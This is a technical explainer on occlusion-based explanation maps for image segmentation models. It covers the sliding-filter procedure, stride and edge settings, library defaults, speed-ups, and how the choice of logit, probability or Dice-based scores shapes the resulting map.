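# Explaining image segmentation models by occlusion and noise: sliding filters, their settings and their limits

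## Segmentation models and what an occlusion map is meant to explain

Image segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car, rider or sky, to every pixel of an image, whereas a classifier assigns one label to the whole image. A segmentation model returns these labels as a second image, called a mask, which is usually the same size as the original. Hospitals use segmentation to outline organs and tumours in scans, and driving systems use it to tell road from pavement.

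The models are neural networks, often with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a pixel got its label. Occlusion is one of the simplest ways to investigate. One hides a small part of the image, runs the model again, compares the new output with the old one and moves on to the next part. The result is an occlusion map, a heatmap that shows how the output changed when each part of the image was hidden.

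### From logits to a mask

For an image of $H \times W$ pixels and $K$ classes, the network computes $H \times W \times K$ numbers. Each is a logit, the model's raw score for one class at one pixel, and it can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits at a pixel into probabilities that add up to one. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, write it as

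$$p_k(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(a_k(\mathbf{x}))}{\sum_{k'=1}^{K} \exp(a_{k'}(\mathbf{x}))}$$

where $a_k(\mathbf{x})$ is the logit of class $k$ at pixel $\mathbf{x}$. Suppose the logits at one pixel are 2 for sky, 1 for tree and 0 for building. The probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the mask records "sky", the class with the highest value. If hiding some part of the image lowers the sky logit to 1.2, the probability of sky falls to 0.47. The mask still records "sky". A good deal can therefore happen in the logits before anything happens in the mask.

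Three architectures recur in work on explaining segmentation. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016, the journal version of a 2014 paper) turned image classifiers into fully convolutional networks (FCNs) by recasting their last layers as convolutions. An FCN produces a coarse grid of class scores, which further layers enlarge to pixel resolution. U-Net, designed for biomedical images, has a contracting path that gathers context at ever lower resolution and a roughly symmetric expanding path that restores the detail. *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepLabV3, which is built around atrous convolution. This method spaces the weights of a convolution apart so that it covers a wider area at the same resolution. DeepLabV3 also feeds a pooled summary of the whole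 image into every output pixel.

That last addition matters for occlusion because of the receptive field, the part of the input that can influence a given output pixel. For VGG-16, a classification network that early segmentation models reused, *Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs* (2014) gives a receptive field of 404 × 404 pixels when the network runs convolutionally over a larger image. Hiding something outside that window cannot change the logits at that output pixel. In DeepLabV3, the pooled summary extends every output pixel's receptive field to the entire image, so hiding any part of the image could change the logits at any pixel. It takes an experiment to find out which input pixels do affect a given output pixel, because the receptive field only shows which ones could.

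### Measuring the overlap of two masks

Two measures of overlap come up constantly. Suppose the original prediction, the mask for the untouched image, marks 100 pixels as car. With part of the image hidden, the model marks 80 pixels as car, and 72 of them also belong to the original 100. The Dice coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2 \times 72}{100 + 80} = 0.80$$

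Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared area by the area that at least one of the masks covers:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{72}{100 + 80 - 72} = 0.67$$

Dice equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so both metrics rank single pairs of masks in the same order. But their averages over several classes or images can give different rankings.

Benchmarks compare the model's mask with one drawn by people. DeepLabV3, for instance, reached a mean IoU of 85.7% on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. An occlusion experiment can instead compare the mask predicted after occlusion with the model's original prediction, which requires no human annotation. The score then measures how much the mask changed, not whether it was correct. A Dice of 1 means that hiding the region did not change the mask, which may have been wrong from the start.

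### Why the mask does not explain itself

A segmentation mask shows where the model put a class, but it doesn't explain the prediction, because the evidence for that class may lie elsewhere in the image. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, trained a U-Net on Cityscapes, a collection of annotated street scenes, and drew a heatmap for the class sky. The brightest area fell on a tree, and they wrote that the tree pixels "may be highly informative" for predicting sky. Gipiškis (2025), in the doctoral dissertation *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*, makes the stronger claim that the U-Net detects the sky primarily because of the nearby trees. One heatmap is not enough evidence for that claim, especially as nobody removed the tree to test whether the model would still predict sky.

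In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) show a photograph in which a segmentation network labelled a cow on a road as a horse. When they removed the context, meaning all the pixels outside the object, the network labelled the cow correctly. They attribute the error to the training data, in which horses appear on roads more often than cows do. The faulty mask shows the wrong label but not the road's role in producing it.

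Correct masks can also depend on context. On Cityscapes, Hoyer and colleagues worked out which surroundings best preserved the network's prediction for each object. For riders that the network labelled correctly, 22% of the weight fell on bicycles. For riders that it mistook for pedestrians, 10% fell on bicycles and 24% on buildings. Using a bicycle as evidence for a rider is not obviously a fault, but anyone deploying such a model would want to know about it, because the model could mislabel a rider whose bicycle is out of view.

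### Changing the image or taking the gradient

Removing the road from around the cow is a perturbation. Perturbation methods change the input, run the model again and record the difference in the output. Gradient methods leave the image alone and use one backward pass through the network to calculate how fast a chosen output would change with each input pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for classifiers, with the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. A segmentation model has no single class score, and Vinogradova and colleagues substituted the sum of the logits for class $c$ over a chosen set of output pixels $\mathcal{M}$:

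$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{M}} y^c_{ij}$$

Seg-Grad-CAM sums the model's scores for a class over a set of pixels, which can be one pixel, one object or the whole image. It takes the gradient of this sum with respect to feature maps inside the network (the grids of activations that a layer produces), averages the gradient over each map to get a weight, and adds up the weighted maps.

The two families differ most plainly in how much computation they need. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. An occlusion map takes a forward pass for every position of the hidden region, and Fleuret notes in the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input* that the ideal number of positions is the number of pixels. Shelhamer and colleagues report about a tenth of a second per 500 × 500 image for their FCN. At that speed, one position per pixel means 250,000 runs and roughly seven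 hours for a single map. Newer hardware and batching shorten the wait, but the map still needs 250,000 runs. In practice people use far fewer. In *Seg-XRes-CAM*, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau used 2,000 random masks per explanation with RISE, a perturbation method that hides random patterns of regions and combines the results. At the FCN's speed, 2,000 runs would take a little over three minutes.

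Gradient methods are faster than perturbation methods, but their maps are often noisy, because a derivative describes the effect of a vanishingly small change and neighbouring pixels can have very different derivatives. Hoyer and colleagues averaged their gradient maps over blocks of pixels before comparing them with anything else. An occlusion map is smoother, largely because all the pixels under the hidden square share one result. Perturbation methods can also be noisy, and Hasany and colleagues warn that RISE tends to give spurious explanations when the number of masks is small. However, perturbation methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on a model whose internals are inaccessible.

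### The grey square

Sliding occlusion comes from image classification. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013, published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2014), Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object in a picture or relies on its surroundings. They covered part of the image with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this with the square in other positions. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square as moving in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom across the whole image. Later work usually calls the moving square a filter, but it is unrelated to the convolution filters inside the network.

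In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. Zeiler and Fergus also plotted the most probable label at each position of the square. That label became "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was visible. They concluded that the model was localising the objects. The published figure shows three test images, so it demonstrates the technique better than it supports a general claim about classifiers.

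In their second image, of a car, the strongest feature map in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, yet the class probability fell most when the square covered a wheel. A region can therefore activate the network strongly and still have little influence on its output. Seg-Grad-CAM partly addresses this by weighting its feature maps by their gradients, but a bright tree in a heatmap of activations is still weaker evidence that the sky label depends on the tree than seeing the label disappear when the tree is covered.

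### From one class score to a map

An occlusion experiment is easy to design for a classifier, because each run yields one probability for the class of interest. A segmentation model with the 21 classes of PASCAL VOC yields more than five million logits for a 500 × 500 image, and hiding one square may raise some of them and lower others. The experimenter must therefore first choose which part of the output to explain. This part, the target region, may be one pixel, one object or all the pixels of a class. Single pixels are the easiest to handle mathematically but the least useful, because, as Gipiškis points out, a reader would have to study thousands of maps to understand one class in one image.

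To compare two runs for anything larger, the experimenter has to reduce the output over the target region to a single number, the score, and the choice of score affects the map. Gipiškis describes summing logits as the most popular way to combine pixels, while Hasany and colleagues used the Dice coefficient between the new mask and the original prediction.

In segmentation, unlike in classification, the effect of hiding a square has a location, which may be outside the square. For example, hiding a square over a bicycle may change the labels on the rider's torso or on the pavement behind. Covering the target region itself will often change the mask there simply because the object is no longer visible. A change inside the target region is more informative when only the context is covered, because it shows that the model's labels for the target depend on its surroundings, which can't be seen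 from the mask alone.

Methods carried over from classification can miss this. Hasany and colleagues criticise Seg-Grad-CAM because it gives each feature map one weight for the whole image, so a heatmap for an object in the bottom right corner may highlight the top left. They consider influence over such a distance unlikely, which is plausible for a network with a small receptive field. But DeepLabV3, one of the models they tested, uses a pooled summary of the image, which makes such influence possible in principle. Covering the distant corner would test this directly.

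### No agreed right answer

An explanation of a mask has no ground truth, unlike the mask itself, which can be compared with an annotation that a person drew. Gipiškis doubts that people even agree on what a good explanation would look like. Open questions include whether the map should cover the whole object or only its boundary, whether the most important pixels can lie outside the object, and what the map should show when the outline is right but the class is wrong.

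One partial solution is to test explanations on images where the right answer is known in advance. Hoyer and colleagues generated small grey images of handwritten digits on a background with one texture in its upper half and another in its lower half. In the biased versions, one digit always came with one particular texture. Networks trained on these images segmented that digit worse when the test images broke the link, which confirmed that they had learned the shortcut. A good context explanation should therefore point to the half with the planted texture. Their perturbation method, which searches for the smallest piece of context that preserves the prediction, placed over 90% of its weight on the context in the correct half. Three gradient methods scored close to 50%, about the same as guessing. The result is clear and applies to segmentation, but it comes from the inventors of the winning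 method, which optimises a mask and does not slide a filter. The test also checks only whether a map picks the correct half of a 64 × 64 image, not whether its details are right.

Ordinary photographs have no planted features to check a map against, so researchers usually use a deletion curve instead. They rank the regions of the image by their claimed importance, remove them in that order and plot the score after each removal. If the ranking is good, the score should fall early, which leaves a small area under the curve. An insertion curve plots the score as the regions are restored, starting with the most important. Gipiškis drew deletion curves for occlusion maps of an airplane and a dog. Deletion curves need no annotator, but they test occlusion maps by hiding pixels, which is also how the maps are made, so they can have the same faults.

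## The sliding-filter procedure, step by step

An occlusion map requires a trained model, an image $x$ and four decisions: the filter size, the stride, the filling and the score $S$, which reduces the output over the target region to one number. The score might be the sum of the "airplane" logits over all the pixels the model originally labelled as airplane.

1. Preprocess the image as the model requires, run the model and record the score $S(x)$. Store the target region as well, because it has to stay the same in every later run.
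2. Place the filter in the top-left corner of the image.
3. Replace the pixels under the filter with the filling and leave all the others alone. Call the result $x_k$, where $k$ is the number of the position.
4. Run the model on $x_k$ and compute $S(x_k)$ over the same target region.
5. Record the drop in score, $D_k$.
6. Restore the original pixels and move the filter one stride to the right or, at the end of a row, back to the left edge and one stride down. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the filter has crossed the whole image.
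7. Give each pixel the mean of the drops from all the positions that covered it.

Gipiškis runs essentially this loop on segmentation models, and he normalises the image before applying the filter. If he hid the pixels first and then rescaled the image by its own mean and standard deviation, a black square would shift the value of every pixel, and the drop would mix the effects of the hidden region and the rescaling.

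### The drop and its sign

The change at position $k$ is

$$D_k = S(x) - S(x_k)$$

If the airplane logits add up to 5,000 on the untouched image and 4,600 when the filter covers part of a wing, $D_k$ is 400. The positive sign means that the original pixels supported the prediction better than the filling did. If the sum rises to 5,050 when the filter covers a patch of cloud, $D_k$ is −50, which means the cloud was lowering the airplane score. When the score is the Dice coefficient between the new mask and the original prediction, it starts at its maximum of 1, so $D_k$ always lies between 0 and 1 and cannot show that a region worked against the prediction.

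Software packages store different values in the map. Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity*, the documentation page of an explanation library for TensorFlow, defines the map by the subtraction above, with the class logit as the score. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, instead returns the probability that remains while a region is hidden, so low values mark the important regions. If a user plots both maps with the same colour scale, one will look roughly like the inverse of the other.

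### Averaging over overlapping positions

When the stride is smaller than the filter, several positions cover the same pixel. Let $K(u)$ be the set of positions whose filter covered pixel $u$, and $|K(u)|$ the number of them. The map value is

$$M(u) = \frac{1}{|K(u)|} \sum_{k \in K(u)} D_k$$

With a 30-pixel filter and a stride of 15, four positions cover a typical pixel. If their drops are 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, the pixel gets the average, 0.05. A pixel in the top-left corner lies under only one position and gets that position's drop.

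The formula uses a mean rather than a sum because of this uneven coverage. A sum would make the middle of the image up to four times as bright as the corner even if every position produced the same drop. The pseudocode in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023), which concerns classifiers, adds each relative drop to the hidden pixels, then divides the whole map by its total. That division puts maps on a common scale but does not correct for uneven coverage, because it divides every pixel by the same number. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, averages the differences pixel by pixel, as in the formula.

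Averaging also spreads importance onto neighbouring pixels. Suppose only one 15 × 15 block of the image matters, and every filter covering it produces a drop of 1. With the same filter and stride, that block gets a value of 1, the blocks on its four sides get 0.5 and the diagonal ones get 0.25, although hiding any of those neighbours alone would change nothing. A smaller stride gives a smoother map, but the filter still limits how precisely the map locates the cause.

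MONAI reduces this spreading with a weighted average. Its default filter darkens pixels fully at its centre and hardly at all towards its rim, and each position's result gets the most weight at the pixels it darkened most. MathWorks' MATLAB function *occlusionSensitivity* instead computes one value per position, which gives a very small grid when the stride is coarse. It can then enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which creates soft transitions in the map without additional measurements.

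### How many runs a map needs

A filter $F$ pixels wide that moves in strides of $s$ fits completely into a row of $W$ pixels at

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{W - F}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

positions, where the brackets mean rounding down. The same formula with the height gives the number of rows of positions, and the product of the two is the number of runs. For an image of 640 × 427 pixels, a common size for photographs, a 30-pixel filter with a stride of 30 has 21 × 14 = 294 full positions. The table adds the running time on the assumption that one run takes 50 milliseconds, half of what Shelhamer and colleagues reported for their FCN.

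| Filter | Stride | Full positions | Never covered | Time at 50 ms per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 | 30 | 21 × 14 = 294 | last 10 columns, last 7 rows | 15 seconds |
| 30 × 30 | 15 | 41 × 27 = 1,107 | last 10 columns, last 7 rows | 55 seconds |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 64 × 42 = 2,688 | last 7 rows | 2 minutes 14 seconds |
| 30 × 30 | 1 | 611 × 398 = 243,178 | nothing | 3 hours 23 minutes |

Halving the stride nearly quadruples the number of runs, because the filter takes about twice as many steps in each direction. The uncovered strip stays the same here, since the last full filter ends at column 630 and row 420 with either stride.

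The runs do not depend on the target region, and each one produces logits for every class at every pixel. A single pass of the filter over the image can therefore produce separate maps for the airplane, the background and one wing, if the program computes all three scores before it discards each run's output. A program that handles one target region at a time repeats all the runs for each map.

Default settings differ so much that two people who both "ran occlusion" may have done quite different experiments. Captum moves the filter by one pixel unless the user sets a stride, which corresponds to the last row of the table. Xplique uses a 3-pixel filter with a stride of 3, which takes about 30,000 runs and 25 minutes for the same image. According to its documentation, small values can produce an enormous number of altered copies. MathWorks sets the filter to 20% of the input size and the stride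 to 10%. For a network that accepts the image at 640 × 427, the filter is 128 × 85 pixels and has only 72 full positions. These take under four seconds to run and can show only large structures.

### What happens at the edges

An uncovered strip has no drops to average, so the map has no value there. This gap is harmless if the strip contains empty sky, but it matters if the target region touches the border. MathWorks offers two ways of handling edges. With clipping off, the first filter sits in the top-left corner and the program skips any position where the filter would extend past the image, as in the table. With clipping on, the first filter is centred on that corner, so only a quarter of it lies on the image, and the filters along the edges are smaller than the rest.

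Captum starts with a full filter in the corner and trims the last one in each direction at the image border. For the 30-pixel filter with a stride of 30, this gives 22 × 15 = 330 positions and covers every pixel. But the filter in the bottom-right corner is only 10 × 7 pixels, so it hides 70 pixels instead of 900. A small drop there may only mean that the filter hid very little. One could instead move the last filter back until it ends exactly at the border, which keeps its size constant but adds some overlap.

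Readers cannot always tell from a published filter count which edge rule a program followed. Gipiškis reports maps made with 294 filters of 30 × 30 pixels and with 2,752 filters of 10 × 10. The first number matches the full positions on a 640 × 427 image. The second is 64 × 43, which is one row more than fits. Either the program added a clipped row for the smaller filter, or the image was slightly taller. A height of 430 pixels would produce both counts without clipping. The difference hardly affects his maps, but anyone reproducing them would need the image size and the edge rule as well as the number of filters.

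### Using classification software on a segmentation model

Most of these tools are designed for classifiers, which return one number per class. Captum can select a single number from a larger output, which for a segmentation model means the logit of one class at one pixel. To explain an object, the user has to wrap the model in a short function that returns only the score over the target region. Xplique accepts such a function, and MathWorks sums the activation of the chosen channel over all positions in the image. For a network with one output channel per class, that sum can score the whole class, but not one of several objects of that class.

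The wrapper can go wrong without any error message. By default, MONAI applies a softmax to the model's output for a colour image. If the wrapper returns a single score, its softmax is always 1 and the occlusion map is flat, so the user has to switch this step off. In Captum, the filter also has a depth, because a colour image has three channels. A filter of depth 3 hides all three channels at once. With a depth of 1 and the default stride, the program hides red, green and blue separately, which triples the number of runs and measures the effect of each colour rather than of the whole patch.

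### A published setting for a network with image output

*Synthetic Inflammation Imaging with PatchGAN Deep Learning Networks* (Tolpadi, Luitjens and colleagues, 2023) applied the procedure to networks that return an image instead of a class. A U-Net and a second U-Net trained against a discriminator received MRI slices of the wrist taken before the injection of a contrast agent and predicted how the slices would look afterwards. As in segmentation, a change in the whole output image has to be turned into a value for each hidden region, although these networks output brightness values rather than class labels.

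They set the pixels in a 32 × 32 square to zero, moved the square in strides of 8 pixels and recorded the absolute change in the predicted brightness at each position. Their 512 × 512 slices have 61 × 61 = 3,721 positions, which take about three minutes per slice at 50 milliseconds a run. The last square in each row and column ends exactly at the slice's edge, and 16 squares cover each pixel away from the border. They then gave each pixel the average change over all the squares that had contained it.

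Their description leaves it unclear whether they assigned the total change in the output to the hidden square, as in the formula for $M(u)$, or added each output pixel's change at its own location. The second method would show where the prediction is sensitive, not which parts of the input it depends on. They probably used the first, because dividing by the number of covering squares makes sense only for that method. Taking the absolute value removes the sign of the change, which is reasonable for brightness because neither a rise nor a fall counts as support.

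Tolpadi and colleagues took two further steps that make their maps hard to compare with others. They divided the values by the brightness of the original pixels, so that bright tissue would not dominate, and displayed only the top 5%. The maps highlighted the joints between the small bones of the wrist, where inflammation matters most to a radiologist, and to some extent the muscles. They call this encouraging, but dividing by brightness weakens the evidence because it raises the values of dark regions whether or not the network relied on them more.

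### Fewer and cheaper runs

The easiest way to save time is to skip positions where the filter lies outside the receptive field of every pixel in the target region, because $D_k$ is zero there. MONAI lets the user restrict the analysis to a box, which also saves time, but the user has to decide whether anything outside the box could affect the result.

The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can handle as many altered copies at once as its memory allows. By default, Xplique processes 32 copies at a time, MONAI 16 and Captum one. If a batch of 16 took 200 milliseconds, the 294 positions would need 19 batches, which would take just under four seconds instead of 15.

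More time can be saved because altered copies of an image are almost identical. Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, stored the output of every layer for the untouched image and, for each filter position, recomputed only the part of each layer that the hidden pixels could affect. That part grows from layer to layer because each convolution combines neighbouring values. Their tool, Krypton, produced the same maps up to five times faster than batching alone, and up to 35 times faster when they accepted some loss of heatmap quality.

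Nakandala and colleagues tested only classifiers. The idea should carry over to the convolutional layers of a segmentation model, but DeepLabV3's pooled summary of the whole image would limit the gain. Unlike plain occlusion, the method also needs access to the model's layers.

### Reusing untouched tiles

Medical scans allow a simpler kind of reuse. A three-dimensional scan is often too large for the network, so the program cuts it into overlapping tiles, predicts each tile separately and combines the results. *Improving the U-Net Configuration for Automated Delineation of Head and Neck Cancer* (2025), for example, uses tiles of 320 × 320 × 64 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that start 80 × 80 × 16 voxels apart. A voxel well inside a large enough scan would lie in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tiles. Predicting one scan can thus take dozens of runs, and an occlusion map requires that many for each filter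 position.

The network processes one tile at a time, so a tile's logits depend only on the voxels inside it. A tile that the filter hasn't touched therefore has the same logits as in the original run. Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, used this to speed up explanations of nnU-Net, a self-configuring segmentation system, on whole-body CT scans. Their program runs the network once on the unaltered scan and stores each tile's logits under the tile's coordinates. For each altered scan, it runs the network only on tiles that contain hidden voxels and retrieves the other tiles' logits from storage.

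The program has to store the logits of each tile as well as the finished mask, because a voxel's final value is a weighted average over several tiles, and the filter may have touched only some of them. One tile of 320 × 320 × 64 voxels needs about 26 megabytes per class at 32-bit precision, so Brioso and colleagues keep the logits in the computer's main memory instead of on the graphics card. The model must also return the same output whenever it gets the same tile, so they switched off test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over transformed copies of the input. Normalisation has to come before the hiding here too, or a hidden region would alter every tile in the scan.

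If a fraction $h$ of the tiles comes from storage, the ideal speed-up is $1/(1-h)$. Brioso and colleagues, whose attribution method hides many regions at once, measured $h$ on eight scans. It averaged 32.4% for whole organs, 30.2% for pieces of organs and 15.0% for regular blocks that ignored anatomy, which gives ideal speed-ups of 1.48, 1.43 and 1.18.

Their paper, from April 2026, reports computational savings of 15% to 30%. These figures match the shares of reused tiles, and the paper gives no running time without reuse, so they are better read as work avoided than as measured time savings. The timings are still consistent with a real gain. An altered scan took 3.58, 3.57 and 4.41 seconds in the three settings, and dividing each time by the share of tiles the network still had to process gives between 5.1 and 5.3 seconds. Running time therefore seems to have depended almost entirely on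 the recomputed tiles. Even so, 2,000 altered versions of one scan took more than two hours.

A single sliding filter should leave far more tiles untouched than a method that hides many regions together. A 2,048 × 2,048 image cut into 512 × 512 tiles that start 128 pixels apart yields 169 tiles. A 30-pixel filter near the middle touches between 16 and 25 of them, so stored logits could be reused for at least 85% of the tiles, for an ideal speed-up of nearly seven times or more. This speed-up is calculated, not measured, and it depends on the image being much larger than the tile. If the network processes a 640 × 427 photograph in one piece, every filter position touches the only tile, so storing its logits saves nothing.

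## Scoring the change in a segmentation mask

The score $S$ determines which changes in the logits reach the occlusion map. An invented example makes the options easier to compare. A model with two classes, airplane and background, labels 20,000 pixels of a photograph as airplane. The background logit is 0 everywhere, and the airplane logit is 4 at every airplane pixel, which gives those pixels a probability of 0.98. A 30 × 30 filter then stops at three places:

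- On the fuselage, it hides 900 airplane pixels. Their logit falls from 4 to −4, so they become background. Nothing else changes.
- On the runway, it hides only context. The logit falls from 4 to −1 at 40 pixels along the edge of the airplane, and these become background.
- On a hangar, it also hides only context. The logit falls from 4 to 3 at 5,000 airplane pixels, but the mask stays the same.

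The table gives the drop $D_k$ for each position under five common scores.

| Score | Fuselage | Runway | Hangar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits summed over the original airplane pixels | 7,200 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Logits summed over the pixels now labelled airplane | 3,600 | 160 | 5,000 |
| Mean probability over the original airplane pixels | 0.043 | 0.0014 | 0.0074 |
| Dice with the original prediction | 0.023 | 0.0010 | 0 |
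| IoU with the original prediction | 0.045 | 0.0020 | 0 |

The hangar is the most important of the three places under one of these scores and has no importance at all under two others.

### Sums of logits

The simplest score is the sum that Seg-Grad-CAM uses, $\sum_{u \in A} a_c(u; x_k)$, over a fixed target region $A$. Here $a_c(u; x_k)$ is the logit of class $c$ at pixel $u$ when the filter is at position $k$. The sum measures how much raw support for the class remains in $A$. It changes long before any label does, as at the hangar. Its size depends on the area of the object, so a drop of 5,000 means little until it is divided by the number of pixels.

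This sum can also drop when the prediction has not changed, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If hiding a patch lowered both the airplane and the background logit by 1 at all 20,000 pixels, the sum would fall by 20,000, more than anything in the table, while every probability stayed the same. Subtracting the highest logit among the other classes at each pixel before summing would prevent this.

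Gipiškis also uses a sum whose set of pixels changes from run to run. It includes only the pixels that the model currently assigns to the class:

$$S_{\text{assigned}}(x_k) = \sum_{u} [\hat{c}(u; x_k) = c]\, a_c(u; x_k)$$

Here $\hat{c}(u; x_k)$ is the predicted class, and the square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. This score combines the area predicted as airplane, anywhere in the image, with the model's confidence in that prediction. The drop of 3,600 at the fuselage comes from 900 pixels leaving the mask, but a fall of 0.18 in the logit of each of the 20,000 pixels would produce the same drop. If 900 sky pixels entered the mask with a logit of 4 as the fuselage pixels left it, the score would not change.

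The sum also jumps when a pixel's label changes. If the background logit is 3 and the airplane logit falls from 3.1 to 2.9, the pixel is no longer labeled airplane and the sum drops by 3.1. Enlarging the mask can also lower the sum, because a pixel with logits of −1 for airplane and −2 for background is labeled airplane and contributes −1.

A score of zero for the summed logits is easy to interpret because it almost always means the class has vanished from the mask. In one of Gipiškis's deletion curves, the airplane logits reached zero once black 10 × 10 squares covered 20–30% of the image. Maps based on this sum also looked more sensitive to him than his Dice maps, which makes sense because Dice changes only when the labels do.

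### Mean probability

Averaging the class probability over the target region gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$S_{\text{prob}}(x_k) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{u \in A} p_c(u; x_k)$$

This score measures how confident the model still is, on average, that these pixels belong to the class. It can be compared between objects of different sizes, and adding the same amount to every logit at a pixel does not change it. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) uses the change in mean probability to explain flood masks predicted from satellite radar images.

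Probabilities near 0 and 1 barely change even when the logits change a lot. With two classes, a fall in the difference between their logits from 10 to 7 lowers the probability of the leading class by 0.0009, while an equal fall from 1 to −2 lowers it by 0.61. Regions that support a very confident prediction can therefore look unimportant if the remaining evidence is enough to keep the prediction confident.

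Rises and falls in probability can also cancel in an average. If hiding a patch raises the probability by 0.1 in one half of the airplane and lowers it by 0.1 in the other, the mean does not change. In their perturbation method, Hoyer and colleagues avoid this by setting every rise to zero before averaging, so this example would give a drop of 0.05. However, the score can then no longer identify regions that weaken the prediction.

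A small drop in one output does not mean that the other outputs were stable. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines bird classifiers that score named attributes as well as predicting a class. In one model, blurring the body part an attribute refers to lowered the attribute's probability by only 0.034 on average, but changed the predicted class in 19.4% of cases. In segmentation, a score for the airplane could likewise stay almost constant while the labels around it changed.

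### Dice, IoU and the outline

The Dice score is the Dice coefficient between $P_0$, the set of pixels the model assigns to the class in the untouched image, and $P_k$, the set it assigns to the class when the filter is at position $k$.

Dice and IoU show whether a person who receives only the mask would receive a different one. They do not measure the model's confidence. For small changes, IoU drops about twice as much as Dice, so a cut-off chosen for one does not suit the other.

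Both also depend on the size of the object. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025), a paper on medical segmentation, notes that Dice is less sensitive to segmentation differences in larger regions. Losing 40 pixels lowers the airplane's Dice score by 0.001, but it would lower the score of a 400-pixel object by 0.053. The paper also points out that drawing a mask slightly too large or too small affects Dice about as much as marking an unrelated region by mistake. Dice alone therefore cannot show whether the 40 pixels came from all around the outline or from the tip of one wing.

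Other scores are more sensitive to the outline. *Geometric Collapse* (2026) compares outputs of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which produces masks without class names, with its output for the clean image. One of its scores is the share of all image pixels that switch between foreground and background. Another is the IoU of the boundaries alone, drawn one pixel wide. If a round object of 20,000 pixels grew by one pixel on every side, its Dice would still be about 0.99, but its old and new boundaries would hardly overlap. Boundary IoU therefore detects small shifts well, but it is a poor measure of how much they matter.

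### Original prediction or ground truth

All the scores so far use the original prediction as their reference. Dice does so directly, and the sums do so through the choice of target region. Gipiškis instead defines Dice and IoU as overlap with the ground truth, the mask drawn by a person. The formula is the same, but the scores then show what the model's accuracy depends on rather than what its output depends on.

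Suppose the true car covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks those plus 200 pixels of its shadow. The Dice with the ground truth is 0.909. When the filter hides a nearby region, the model drops the shadow and marks the car exactly. Dice with the ground truth rises to 1, so $D_k$ is −0.091 and the region appears harmful. Dice with the original prediction falls from 1 to 0.909, so $D_k$ is +0.091 and the region appears supportive. Both results are right, because the region supported the model's mistake of including the shadow. The two reference masks give the same result only if the original prediction was correct.

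The original prediction is the better reference for explaining a particular mask, while the ground truth is more useful for finding conditions under which a model fails. In *Investigation of biases in convolutional neural networks for semantic segmentation*, Güllmar, Jacobsen and colleagues (2022) rotated brain scans in 361 combinations of two angles and plotted the Dice score against the ground truth for each. Their heatmaps have angles rather than image positions on the axes, and show the orientations at which the network loses accuracy.

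For a second network, which outlines nerve tracts, they estimated the reference by combining the network's own segmentations of 289 rotated copies. The Dice score against this consensus measures consistency, so a mistake the network made at every angle would become part of the reference and would not lower the score.

### True-positive, false-positive and soft Dice scores

Brioso and colleagues, who hide groups of regions in CT scans, combine logits with a comparison of masks. Within a region $R$ that an expert has selected, they compute

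$$S_{\text{TP}} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{u \in R \cap P_0 \cap P_k} a_c(u; x_k), \qquad S_{\text{FP}} = -\frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{u \in (R \cap P_k) \setminus P_0} a_c(u; x_k)$$

where $k$ now stands for one altered version of the scan. The true-positive score adds up the logits at voxels that were in the original mask and still are. The false-positive score does the same for voxels that have joined the mask, with a minus sign. In both names, "true" and "false" refer to agreement with the original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct.

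Their soft Dice score weights logits by +1 inside the original mask and −1 outside it, so it equals the sum of the other two scores. *On the dice loss gradient and the ways to mimic it* (2023) describes the usual meaning of the term, a training objective that replaces the yes-or-no labels in the Dice formula with probabilities. That version has a maximum of 1, whereas the score of Brioso and colleagues is measured in logits and has no fixed maximum.

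Separating the true-positive and false-positive scores solves one problem with $S_{\text{assigned}}$. If the airplane lost 900 pixels and gained 900 sky pixels, all with a logit of 4, the two scores would each fall by 0.18 and soft Dice would fall by 0.36. These figures assume a divisor $|R|$ of 20,000 and sums that include the sky pixels.

Brioso and colleagues' definition of $R$ doesn't match their reported scores. They describe $R$ as part of the model's own prediction, so it should contain no voxels outside the original mask and the false-positive score should always be zero. Since they report non-zero values, they probably summed over a larger region, perhaps the box they draw around the expert's selection.

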